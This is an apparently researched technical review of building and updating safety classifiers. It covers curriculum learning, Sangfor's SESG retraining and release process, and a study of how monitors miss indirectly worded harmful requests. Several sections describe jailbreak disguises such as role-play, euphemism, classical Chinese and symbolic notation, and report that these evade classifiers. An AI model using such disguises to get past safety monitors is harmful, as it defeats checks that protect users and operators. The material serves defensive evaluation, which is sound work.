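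Ordering training from easy to hard is a much older idea than language models. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) traces the first experiment to 1927, when researchers trained dogs on a visual discrimination task with and without a curriculum. The best-known machine learning paper on it is *Curriculum Learning* (2009) by Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, who found that models reached a good solution faster when the examples went from easy to hard than when they came in random order.

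### Difficulty scores and pacing schedules

*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) describes a curriculum in terms of a scoring function, an order and a pacing function. The scoring function gives each example a difficulty, such as its loss under an earlier model. The order can be easiest first, hardest first or random. The pacing function $g(t)$ sets how many examples are available at training step $t$, and the model trains on a random draw from the first $g(t)$ examples in the order.

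Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, use a pacing schedule that comes from machine translation. If training lasts $T$ steps and starts with a share $c_0$ of the examples, the share available at step $t$ is

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

With 4,000 examples and $c_0 = 0.2$, training starts on the easiest 800. The pool grows to about 2,117 after a quarter of the run, 2,884 at the halfway point and 3,487 at three quarters. The first quarter adds about 1,317 examples and the last only 513, so the model has more time to learn from each new example as the examples get harder.

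When the training pool grows from easy to hard, the 800 easiest examples are available throughout the run and the hardest only near the end, so the model trains on the easy examples many more times than on the hard ones. If the resulting classifier is better, the extra training on easy examples could be the reason, rather than the order.

### Self-paced learning

A difficulty score can also go out of date during training, because an example that was hard at the start may be easy by the middle. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, proposed a method that recalculates difficulty as the model learns. It includes an example only while its loss is below a limit $\lambda$, and the limit rises over time. Leaving out a term that keeps the model's weights small, the method minimizes

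$$\sum_i v_i L_i(w) - \lambda \sum_i v_i, \qquad v_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

$L_i(w)$ is the loss on example $i$ for a model with weights $w$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the example is included. Including an example adds $L_i(w) - \lambda$ to the total, so it lowers the total only if the loss is below the limit $\lambda$. The method alternates between choosing examples and training on them, then raises $\lambda$ and repeats.

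The table shows five invented examples from a gambling policy over three stages. Each loss is measured at the start of the stage, and the examples that the method includes are in bold.

| Example | Label | Stage 1, limit 0.5 | Stage 2, limit 1.5 | Stage 3, limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a betting system | Harmful | **0.11** | **0.05** | **0.05** |
| Article on betting fraud | Harmless | **0.36** | **0.22** | **0.16** |
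| Betting guide framed as a maths lesson | Harmful | 1.20 | **0.92** | **0.36** |
| Betting guide framed as role-play | Harmful | 2.30 | 1.61 | **1.05** |
| Anti-gambling leaflet, mislabelled | Harmful | 3.91 | 4.20 | 4.61 |

The loss on the role-play request falls before the classifier has trained on it, because the classifier has learned something about betting guides from the plainer examples. The same learning raises the loss on the leaflet, because the classifier gives less probability to the wrong label as it improves, so the leaflet never enters training and does no harm.

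This protection depends on the mislabeled examples being the ones whose loss stays high. If the easier examples hadn't helped the classifier with the role-play request, the loss on that request might have stayed above 3.0, and the method would have left out the most useful example. Self-paced learning therefore selects examples as well as ordering them, unless the limit eventually rises enough to include them all. A fixed curriculum that trained on two examples, then three, then all five would have included the leaflet in the last stage.

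### Why order might matter, and why it might not

The usual argument for starting with easy examples is that they establish a stable boundary. Plain requests and ordinary harmless text show the classifier what the policy forbids, and later examples extend that lesson to unfamiliar forms. A classifier that started with the role-play request could instead learn that role-play is harmful, and then have to unlearn it.

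Wrong labels are another reason to train on easy examples first. Mislabelled examples tend to look hard, so an easy-to-hard schedule puts many of them near the end, when the classifier has already learned the correct pattern from clean examples. If the schedule adds harder examples to a growing pool, the classifier also trains on the mislabelled ones fewer times.

Neural networks tend to learn easy examples first even when the data is shuffled. Wu and colleagues trained 142 combinations of image classifier and training method and found that similar networks learned the images in a similar order. Starting with hard examples changed that order, but starting with easy ones barely did. An easy-to-hard curriculum may therefore impose an order the network would have followed anyway.

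Repeated passes through the data can also wash out the effect of order, and late examples can overwrite what the model learned from early ones. A toy model shows when each happens. Suppose a model consists of one number $w$, and each example pulls it towards a target $y$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - w)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Two easy examples have the target 0 and a hard one has the target 1, so the best compromise is their average, 1/3. With $\eta = 0.5$ and a single pass starting from $w = 0$, the model ends at 0.5 if the hard example comes last and at 0.125 if it comes first. The most recent examples dominate. With $\eta = 0.01$ and many passes, it settles at about 0.337 or 0.330, so the order makes almost no difference.

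In practice, training often reduces the step size as it goes on, so an easy-to-hard schedule presents the hard examples when each one can change the model least. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but also limits what the classifier can learn from hard examples with correct labels.

### The evidence from image classifiers

Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when curricula help. In their main experiment, each model trained for the equivalent of 100 passes through the data. They tried 180 pacing schedules with examples ordered easy first, hard first or randomly. The best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck, so they also trained 540 models in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as one of their baselines.

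None of the three orders gave a statistically significant improvement over ordinary training. Adding examples to a growing training pool in random order worked as well as adding easy ones first, so any small benefit from the schedules seems to come from the changing size of the pool.

When training was short, however, easy-to-hard schedules gave a clear benefit, both at 1,760 steps (about five passes through the data) and at 352 steps (about one pass). They also helped when the experimenters deliberately added wrong labels. Hard-first schedules didn't help in either case.

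Both conditions resemble the retraining of a safety classifier, which often takes only a few passes and uses generated examples with some wrong labels. But a safety classifier usually starts from a pretrained language model, so five passes, which left these image classifiers undertrained, may be enough for it.

The benefit of a curriculum when some labels are wrong may also come more from selecting examples than from ordering them. Some of the schedules needed 1.6 times the length of the run to reach the full training set, so the last examples were never used. When easy examples go first, this leaves out many of the mislabelled ones. The theory paper on teacher-student networks also analyses a setting in which a curriculum brings no benefit under standard training.

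### MrGuard: from plain translations to local slang

In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built a classifier for prompts in several languages. They first fine-tuned a language model on about 30,000 English examples and some translations, each with written reasoning. They then translated another 2,000 English prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian, and had GPT-4o-mini write two harder variants of each translation, with slang and references to local places, food and institutions.

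To measure difficulty, they translated each variant back into English and compared its embedding with that of the original prompt. Variants with a cosine similarity above 0.85 were level 0, those between 0.7 and 0.85 were level 1, and those below 0.7 were level 2. The curriculum began with level 0 and added one level in each of the next two stages. These stages used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and is trained to favour those with above-average rewards.

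An earlier version of the paper, *MR. GUARD* (2025), reports F1 on five test sets with and without the curriculum. These are the averages:

| Training | Languages in the training data | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 90.61 | 88.06 |
| With reinforcement learning | 93.35 | 90.79 |
| With reinforcement learning and the curriculum | 94.40 | 92.81 |

The curriculum improved scores on every test set, adding about one point on languages in the training data and two on other languages. This is the most encouraging result for a curriculum in a text safety classifier, but there are several reasons for caution.

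Neither version of the paper specifies whether the model without the curriculum trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Even if that model did, the curriculum model would have had more practice on the easier prompts because its pool of examples grew during training.

Three of the five test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that blocked everything would have a perfect F1 on them. A gain on these sets may mean only that the classifier blocks more. The other two sets include harmless prompts, and on those the curriculum added 0.7 to 2.1 points.

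The gain also depends on the thresholds that separate the difficulty levels. MrGuard reports results for six other pairs of thresholds. For languages in the training data, the average F1 with these pairs ranged from 93.15 to 93.95, compared with 93.35 without a curriculum. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, the curriculum model did slightly worse than the one without. The mean gain over the six pairs was about 0.2 points, compared with one point for the chosen pair. Without repeated runs, it's hard to know whether the chosen pair is better or just had a lucky run.

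A curriculum might help partly because it delays wrong labels as well as difficult language. Native speakers rated 100 of the project's sentences in each of three languages, giving 0 if the safety label no longer fit, 1 if the label fit but the meaning had changed, and 2 if the label fit and the meaning was the same. In Arabic, plain translations averaged 1.98 and the hardest variants 1.32. With an average of 1.32, anywhere from none to 34% of the labels could be wrong. If a sizeable share were wrong, correcting them might have brought much of the same benefit as the curriculum.

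### RealGuard: gradually removing the written reasoning

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) order the form of the task from easy to hard, rather than the examples. Their classifier starts from GuardReasoner. To keep the benefit of its written reasoning without the delay, they trained the model to reason in latent states, lists of numbers that it feeds back to itself in place of words.

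Each training example has written reasoning for GuardReasoner's three questions, and the curriculum replaces one piece of reasoning at a time:

| Passes through the data | Reasoning in latent states | Reasoning still in words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Harmful request | Refusal, harmful answer |
| 3–4 | Harmful request, refusal | Harmful answer |
| 5–10 | All three | None |

To test the curriculum, the team trained another model with all three pieces already replaced, from the same starting point and with the same settings. These are the average F1 scores for the three questions, along with the standard deviation over three full RealGuard runs with different random seeds:

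| Model size | With the curriculum | Without it | Difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 82.69 | 82.18 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| 3B | 84.41 | 84.03 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 8B | 85.02 | 83.97 | 1.05 | 0.12 |

The comparison uses one run of each kind. If runs without the curriculum vary as much as runs with it, chance would produce differences with a standard deviation of about 0.28 points at 3B, so the 0.38-point gap at that size could easily be noise. The gap at 8B is much too large to be noise. All three gaps favour the curriculum, although the smallest model was slightly better at judging requests without it (79.57 compared with 79.21).

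This comparison is cleaner than MrGuard's because the examples and settings match. It supports changing gradually from written to latent reasoning, but most operators retraining a classifier don't need to make that change. Since every stage uses the whole training set, the experiment can't show whether plain requests should come before disguised ones.

### FlowGuard: from clean images to noisy ones

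Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, train a classifier that checks images while a generator is still making them. The generator starts from random noise and removes it over 50 steps. Checking early saves computing time, but the image is still hard to make out at that point.

The curriculum has four stages. The classifier first trains on fairly clean images from steps 30 to 49, then moves to earlier ranges of steps 25 to 45, 20 to 40 and finally 20 to 30. The team compared this with a classifier trained at a fixed noise level. The curriculum classifier had an F1 of about 0.75 on the noisiest test images and 0.95 on the cleanest. The fixed-noise classifier peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25, close to the noise level it was trained on, and fell to 0.67 by step 49.

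The large gap at step 49 is not surprising, because only the curriculum version had trained on nearly clean images. A version trained on all the same steps in shuffled order would have separated the effect of order from the effect of wider coverage. FlowGuard acknowledges that the model remains sensitive to the order and weighting of the training samples.

The result is some evidence that late stages of training don't overwrite what the classifier learned in early ones. The last stage contained no images from after step 30, yet the classifier still did best on the cleanest images. But clean and noisy versions of a picture have the same content, so training on one probably helps with the other. This is less likely for a request disguised in classical Chinese and a plain request for gambling advice, which have much less in common.

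### The missing test on flagged text

No published study seems to have tested whether training from easy to hard on text that operators flagged in deployment produces a better content safety classifier than training on the same examples in shuffled order.

Kumar, Smith and Yadav come close to the right design, but for the language model that writes the answers. They train it by direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. To score difficulty, they let the untrained model answer each prompt and compare the embedding $e$ of its answer $\hat y$ with those of the safe answer $y^+$ and the unsafe answer $y^-$:

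$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y^-})$$

A high $m$ marks an easy example, because the model's own answer is already closer to the safe one. The paper compares five ways of training on the same data, including shuffled and fully sorted order. Its preferred method reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar test sets by 13.6 percentage points on average, and the success rate of jailbreaks by 16.5. These effects are large, but they reflect the combined method, not just the ordering. The method divides training into three stages and, after each one, updates the reference model that limits how far training can move the answers.

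*What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) isolates order more strictly in a study of mathematical reasoning. It keeps the data, training objective and computing budget fixed, and changes only whether the examples come in random order, from easy to hard or from hard to easy. An operator could do the same with a batch of flagged cases and their generated variants, after people had checked the labels. It would need these versions:

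| Version | Order | How often each example is used |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | Random | Equally |
| Easy to hard | Easiest third, middle third, hardest third | Equally |
| Hard to easy | The reverse | Equally |
| Growing pool, easy first | Easy examples enter first | Easy ones more often |
| Growing pool, random entry | Examples enter at random | Early entrants more often |
| Weighted shuffle | Random | As in the growing pool with easy first |

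Comparing "easy to hard" with "shuffled" would measure the effect of order alone. Comparing the easy-first pool with the weighted shuffle would show whether order still matters when each example is used the same number of times in both. If these two did equally well, an operator could add copies of the easy examples and shuffle.

All versions should train for the same number of steps, starting from the same deployed classifier, which would also supply the difficulty scores. The experimenters should rank harmful and harmless examples separately. Most of the hard examples in Sangfor's gambling batch were harmful, so ranking the whole batch together could fill the last stage mostly with harmful text and push the classifier towards blocking too much. It would also be worth repeating the comparison with a constant step size, and again after reversing 5% of the labels to see whether any benefit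 depends on bad labels.

The main measure should be recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, on flagged cases collected after the training set was complete. Separate tests on older harms and harmless look-alikes would show whether the last training stage had made the classifier worse at content it used to classify correctly.

Detecting small differences requires repeated runs. If average F1 varies between runs by 0.2 points, as it did for RealGuard at 3B, each version would need about eight runs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. Recall at a low false positive rate probably varies more and would need more runs. The compute is still manageable, since training the 1B version of RealGuard takes about 24 GPU-hours and 48 such runs would take about 1,150. Until somebody runs these experiments, shuffling is a sensible default. Operators with little training time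 or many doubtful labels have the most reason to try an easy-to-hard schedule.

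## Retraining and release: six rounds of a production system

After choosing training examples, an operator still has to retrain the classifier and decide whether the new version should replace the one in service. Sangfor's SESG is a rare case where the whole process is public. Between April and June 2026, SESG took the company's 1.7-billion-parameter classifier through six documented updates, from version 0 to version 6.

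Three updates dealt with disguises (classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols) and three with new topics (false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling).

### From flagged cases to a new version

A round starts when Sangfor's blue team confirms a failure and hands over its written description with at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.

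Language models then generate about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, a model turns the flagged examples into a set of rewriting rules. The system applies these rules to plain requests from a pool that Sangfor's staff have already labelled, with over 50,000 harmful requests and over 50,000 harmless ones. If $s$ is a plain request and $o_1, \dots, o_k$ are the rules chosen for it, the new example is

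$$x = (o_k \circ \cdots \circ o_1)(s)$$

and it keeps the label of $s$. A harmless question about fire drills stays harmless in classical Chinese. The harmful requests in the pool cover ten categories, so the training data can show the disguise with many kinds of harm even if all 30 flagged cases were about one. The rewriting rules still come only from the flagged cases, however.

For a new topic, the models imitate the flagged examples and vary the details. The harmless examples are all close look-alikes, such as a request for material that discourages gambling. For a disguise, only 20–30% of the harmless examples are look-alikes, and the rest are ordinary requests that use the same disguise.

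A model then checks every label against the blue team's written boundary. It uses one set of instructions to find harmless text labelled harmful, such as an academic discussion of probability, and another to find harmful text labelled harmless, such as a betting guide written as neutral analysis. The system also checks the batch as a whole, for instance to confirm that each disguise appears with all ten categories of harm. Examples that fail go back for rewriting, and the selection rule then removes some of the easy ones.

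### Why training restarts from the base model

The system then trains a new classifier on the examples it has kept from this round and all earlier ones. Every version starts from Qwen3-1.7B, a general-purpose language model. The paper's overview gives the deployed version as the starting point instead, but its detailed account and experimental settings both give Qwen3-1.7B. Training takes about six hours on eight H100 processors. That is far longer than training on a few thousand short examples would take, so the training set probably also includes the roughly 200,000 records used to train version 0.

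Ming and colleagues give two reasons for retraining from scratch. Keeping every past scenario in the training data stops the classifier from forgetting earlier ones, and the operator can undo a bad round by removing the badly labelled examples and training again. If version 4 had learned from such examples, a version 5 built on top of it would inherit the errors.

AdaptiveGuard, which does continue from the deployed model, shows what can go wrong. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of updating it on disguised harmful requests alone. Updating every parameter left an F1 of 0.80 on familiar requests. LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, left it at 0.85. The familiar requests consisted of 640 harmful and 314 harmless ones, so a classifier that blocked everything would have an F1 of

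$$\frac{2 \times 640}{2 \times 640 + 314} = 0.803$$

The full update also caught every disguised request in the tests, so it may have taught the classifier to block nearly everything. That is a reason not to train on harmful examples alone, but it doesn't show that continuing from the last version would fail with a balanced training set. Ming and colleagues don't compare continuing with restarting either. Restarting is the more cautious choice, and for a model this small it takes only about 48 GPU-hours a round.

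### The release rule

After training, the system tests the new version on the new scenario and on all the earlier ones, then picks one of three actions:

| F1 on the new scenario | Largest drop on an earlier scenario | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | Any | Generate new training data |
| 95 or more | At most 5 points | Release |
| 95 or more | More than 5 points | Corrective training |
| 90 to 95 | Any | Corrective training |

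Corrective training is a stage of reinforcement learning on all the accumulated data. The classifier answers each example eight times and receives a reward for correct labels. The penalty is larger for missing a harmful request than for a false alarm, and training gives more weight to examples the classifier often gets wrong. The retrained classifier then has to pass the same tests. After a second failure, the system refers the scenario to a person.

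Two of the six rounds needed this stage. It raised F1 from 92.65 to 96.65 on classical Chinese and from 93.46 to 98.44 on role-play. In the role-play round, it also raised the scores on all four earlier scenarios by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Some of these gains may just come from more training, since the stage makes three further passes through the data.

Relying on F1 alone is risky when the test set is small or consists mostly of harmful examples. The test set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful examples and only 56 harmless ones. A classifier that caught all the harmful examples but blocked 13 of the harmless ones would have an F1 of 95.2 and pass, despite a false positive rate of 23%. Separate limits on recall and false positives would prevent such a classifier from passing.

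The 5-point allowance also lets losses accumulate, because the system compares each candidate only with the version before it. Classical Chinese scored 96.65 in version 1 and then went through five more rounds. If it had lost 5 points in each, it would have ended at 71.65, below its version 0 score of 72.68, without breaking the rule.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied this problem, which drug researchers call "bio-creep", in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In their simulation, a new version of a medical classifier could be up to 5 percentage points worse on both recall and specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. Each proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between them, so every two versions lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval policy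 compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended well below where they started. Comparing each version with every previously approved one kept the decline under control. But the stricter policies were slower to approve real improvements. In a simulation where each proposal was much better than the last, the final model under one of these policies was about 4 points worse.

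Sangfor's released versions didn't decline like this, losing at most 0.83 points on any earlier scenario from one version to the next. But in the role-play round, scores on all four earlier scenarios had fallen by 1.5 to 2 points before corrective training. If the role-play score had been 95 instead of 93.46, that version would have qualified for release under the rule.

A release rule that allowed no loss at all would be too strict. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a release rule for a document classifier sold by their company, FlowX.AI. The rule blocks a new version if F1 falls on any label that the customer has marked as critical, or if results get worse on a fixed test set that the developers never train on. In a test on news articles, they deliberately mislabelled 60% of one category, and the rule blocked the resulting classifier, whose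 F1 on that category had fallen from 0.61 to 0.35.

The same rule would have blocked every version from 2 to 6 if applied to Sangfor's earlier scenarios, sometimes because of a single example. For example, the score on dangerous safety advice fell from 99.61 to 99.21 between versions 4 and 5, which is one more error among 184 cases. It would make more sense to allow a drop of one or two points from the best earlier score and to use larger test sets.

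The rule should also cover general benchmarks, which Sangfor's rule omits. F1 on OpenAI's moderation test set fell by 4 points in version 4 and recovered most of that loss in version 5.

### Testing on live traffic and rolling back

Average scores can hide errors that only the new version makes. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls these "negative flips" and measures their rate as

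$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new version wrong} \mid \text{old version right})$$

Suppose the old and new versions are each right on 960 of 1,000 test cases, but the new one fixes 30 old errors and makes 30 new ones. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the negative flip rate is 30/960, or 3.1%. A customer whose requests are among those 30 will only notice that the classifier got worse. Restarting from the base model may cause more of these flips than a small update would, since the new version has to relearn everything. Ming and colleagues report only overall scores, so it's hard to tell whether this happened.

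*Alteron* (2026) tests for a related problem by altering inputs in ways that shouldn't change the verdict. In a small trial of three version changes, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. A version that is better overall can still be less stable when the wording changes, which matters for a classifier because people reword their requests to evade it.

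Even good offline tests can't fully predict how a new version will behave on live traffic. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes two common precautions. In a shadow deployment, the new version processes live traffic, but the operator logs its verdicts without acting on them. In a canary release, the new version's verdicts take effect on a small share of traffic while the operator compares it with the old version.

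*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process at Uber for a classifier that keeps the company's AI agents to their intended tasks. Uber mostly updates the classifier's written policy instead of retraining it, but the release process would work for a retrained model too. Each candidate version must pass on three test sets: one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and borderline cases, and one sampled from live traffic. The test sets exclude the examples that prompted the change and other variants from the same attack campaign. A person reviews the candidate, which then runs in shadow mode and handles limited traffic before full release. If it does worse than expected, Uber stops the rollout and keeps or restores the previous version.

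Shadow mode shows where two versions disagree, but not which one is right. If the new version blocks 200 requests that the old one allowed, it could have caught 200 harmful requests or created 200 false alarms. Pal and colleagues therefore use a separate review to determine which verdict is correct before they count any errors.

Rollback is easiest if the old version is still running. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs new and old versions side by side, so customers can switch gradually and go back if necessary. Restoring the old model may not be enough, because other parts of the system can depend on the model. For example, Sangfor recalculates its novelty threshold after each update, so a rollback would also have to restore the old threshold.

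Changing traffic makes it harder to decide when to roll back. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that such changes can distort the comparison between versions and corrupt the data used to train the new one. If a wave of new attacks arrives during a canary release, the new version may look worse than the old one did the week before. The operator should compare both versions over the same period and test how large a loss should trigger a rollback, instead of choosing a threshold by habit.

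Ming and colleagues mention a release review but don't describe a shadow test or a limited rollout.

### Speed and scores

A normal round takes about 16 hours: two for people to confirm and describe the failure, five to generate examples, three to check and select them, and six to train. Corrective training adds about eight more, for a total of 24. Sangfor took 40 to 90 hours to do the same job by hand, usually with several cycles of labelling and training. These figures exclude the time before anybody notices the problem, which could be much longer.

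In those months, 15 new scenarios needed an update, and SESG handled 14 of them. The other was an attack in a language with little training text, where the models that generate examples are weak. After two failed attempts, the system passed the case to the blue team. Staff had previously handled at most three or four scenarios a month, so 14 in two months roughly doubled the pace.

The table gives F1 for the six documented scenarios. "After its own round" is the score of the first version trained on that scenario. The last column gives the best score among eight public classifiers that Ming and colleagues tested without retraining.

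| Scenario | Version 0 | After its own round | Version 6 | AdaptiveGuard | Best public classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 | 93.59 | 93.39 |
| False territorial claims | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 | 18.80 | 27.05 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 | 70.05 | 88.79 |
| Help with gambling | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 | 86.35 | 84.24 |
| Role-play | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 | 94.49 | 86.59 |
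| Mathematical symbols | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 | 92.52 | 78.35 |

The classifier also got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. On gambling, recall rose from 42.58% to 98.88% while the false positive rate fell from 17.79% to 1.50%. Version 0 caught 97.38% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.87% of harmless ones. After the role-play round, the false positive rate fell to 1.71%, with recall almost unchanged.

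On general benchmarks, the scores mostly rose a little:

| Benchmark | Version 0 | Version 6 | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.29 | 88.46 | 86.09 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.52 | 86.60 | 85.61 |
| XSTest | 79.74 | 82.68 | 83.65 |
| OpenAI moderation | 77.00 | 76.76 | 78.35 |
| CHi-S | 88.54 | 91.55 | 88.54 |
| S-Eval | 93.72 | 94.70 | 92.96 |

AdaptiveGuard did worse than version 6 on all six new scenarios but slightly better on two of the general benchmarks. It trailed most on false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, the two threats that never triggered an update. The comparison favours SESG because people had already confirmed the threats for SESG, while AdaptiveGuard had to detect them itself.

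On the other four scenarios, Ming and colleagues updated AdaptiveGuard with all of SESG's generated examples, including those AdaptiveGuard's detector had missed. It still scored between 2.7 and 11.9 points lower than SESG, although it was sometimes faster. This is better evidence for SESG's training method, but the two systems differed in both training procedure and choice of examples, so the comparison can't show which one mattered.

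### How much of the gain is real

Sangfor has a commercial interest in these results. Two of the paper's authors work at the company, and the lead author did the research as an intern there. The team has released its test sets, so outsiders can check how other classifiers perform on them. The working hours and the 14 successes out of 15 are harder to verify, and the paper gives scores for only six of the 14.

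The starting scores are also low partly because Ming and colleagues chose threats that had got past the deployed classifier. A different classifier might have handled some of them better without retraining. Ming and colleagues trained three other language models on the same original data, and before any updates these scored between 88 and 90 on classical Chinese, compared with 72.68 for Sangfor's version 0. Choosing another base model might therefore have produced most of the improvement on that scenario.

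A higher starting score can't explain the gains on the other scenarios, where the three models started at roughly the same level as version 0 or lower. The one exception was a model that started about 12 points ahead on mathematical symbols. After all six rounds, each model scored above 95 on every scenario, and none lost more than 1.7 points on any general benchmark. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper that the method works and doesn't depend on one lucky training run.

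Public classifiers' low scores on false territorial claims are weak evidence of poor quality. Chinese rules on harmful content cover such claims, but a classifier built for another policy may not be designed to block them.

The reported scores may also be slightly too high because the system seems to use the same test sets to decide when a version is ready. The score on Classical Chinese was 92.65 before corrective training and 96.65 after, and the second figure is also the published result. Any released version must score at least 95 on its new scenario, so it isn't surprising that all six did. The effect is probably small because there were so few attempts per round. Uber's practice of keeping separate test examples would reduce it, provided the system didn't keep reusing those examples to choose between versions.

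Ming and colleagues also tested the classifier on three sets of attacks from published research, which don't come from Sangfor's customers:

| Type of attack | Version 0 | Version 6 | AdaptiveGuard | Best public classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 74.84 | 94.03 | 83.99 | 79.37 |
| Role-play | 82.18 | 97.08 | 98.85 | 97.78 |
| Symbolic logic | 71.47 | 92.36 | 85.32 | 91.42 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard model did about as well as version 6 on role-play, and the largest did about as well on symbolic logic. Both models are public, and neither was retrained on Sangfor's data. SESG therefore closed a large gap in Sangfor's own classifier, but on these two tests it mostly brought the classifier level with what was already available.

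These sets contain only harmful requests, so F1 depends on recall $R$ alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

The role-play scores of 97.08 and 97.78 correspond to catching about 94% and 96% of the attacks, a difference of seven requests out of 529. On symbolic logic, the difference is about eight out of 500, this time in Sangfor's favour.

Sangfor's own role-play test also includes harmless requests. The small Qwen3Guard model scored only 80.47 on it, close to the 79.7 that a classifier would score by blocking everything. The model's success on the published role-play attacks may therefore come partly from blocking role-play in general. Version 6 scored 97.87 on the same test, which is much better evidence that it can distinguish harmful from harmless role-play, at least on traffic like Sangfor's.

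These results all concern single requests or single exchanges. SESG can't yet train on longer conversations, so it can't learn from attacks that look harmless in each message but become harmful over several turns.

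## Detecting disguised and metaphorical requests

Sangfor's updates dealt with classical Chinese, role-play and mathematical symbols, which a person would notice at once. A request can also hide its aim in ordinary prose. These are the main types of disguise:

| Type | What the writer does | Harmless text in the same style |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect wording | Implies the aim instead of stating it, often with an innocent-sounding reason | A shy question about a medical symptom |
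| Euphemism | Replaces a harmful word with a milder one | A vet's advice on putting a dog to sleep |
| Metaphor | Describes a harmful act as if it were something else | A sales plan to "wipe out the competition" |
| Fictional framing | Puts the request in a story or gives it to a character | A scene for a crime novel |
| Unusual form | Changes the language, spelling or notation | A birthday message in cipher |

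A single request can combine several of these, such as a euphemism inside a story.

Harmful words are an easy clue for a classifier to learn, and each disguise removes or weakens it. Indirect wording and euphemism leave the harmful word out. A metaphor uses words from a harmless subject, so the classifier has to work out what they refer to. Fiction may keep the harmful words but surround them with harmless ones. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its own classifier misses requests that imply harm without naming it, and that long, elaborate stories seem to dilute the signs of harm.

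Figurative language can cause labelling errors too. According to *GLiGuard*, annotators sometimes labelled figures of speech as harmful, including "wipe out the competition".

### One request in three wordings

Sripad Karne's *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, published in September 2026, measures how much classifiers depend on explicit wording. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct one states it plainly, and the blunt one spells it out in strong language. Karne kept each original unchanged as the version it fitted best and had a language model write the other two.

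Of the 647 originals, 335 were blunt, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. A classifier trained on a similar mix could do well by looking for explicit wording, because few of the examples would require anything subtler.

Two language models checked that the indirect, direct and blunt versions of each request asked for the same thing. Two people then reviewed 100 sets of the three versions, and judged the intent unchanged in 97% and 100% of the sets, respectively. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but often put the direct and blunt versions in the wrong order. Comparisons between indirect wording and the other two levels are therefore more reliable than comparisons between direct and blunt wording.

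Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, the language model the classifiers were supposed to protect, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt version of 344 requests but answered a softer version.

Karne graded the answers against the original requests, because the softer versions might have been asking for something milder. Two automatic graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of the 344 requests, and human annotators rated nearly all of 200 sampled answers as harmful.

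Karne then tested four classifiers, setting each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat. The first three columns of figures give the share of all 647 requests that each classifier flagged. The fourth gives its recall on the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, and the last gives the number of the 344 softened requests that went unflagged and were answered.

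| Classifier | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Recall on answered indirect requests | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 55% | 153 |

All the classifiers flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. They were also better at catching requests that the language model would have refused anyway. Among indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those that Gemma refused but only 4% of those that Gemma answered.

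The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy and so may depend less on particular words. But its scores cluster so close to 1 that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs, and Karne took a majority vote over three runs.

A looser threshold helps some classifiers much more than others. At a false positive rate of 10%, which would be far too high for most services, WildGuard missed only 39 of the 344 softened requests, while Llama Guard 3 still missed 272.

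### Why a second monitor adds little

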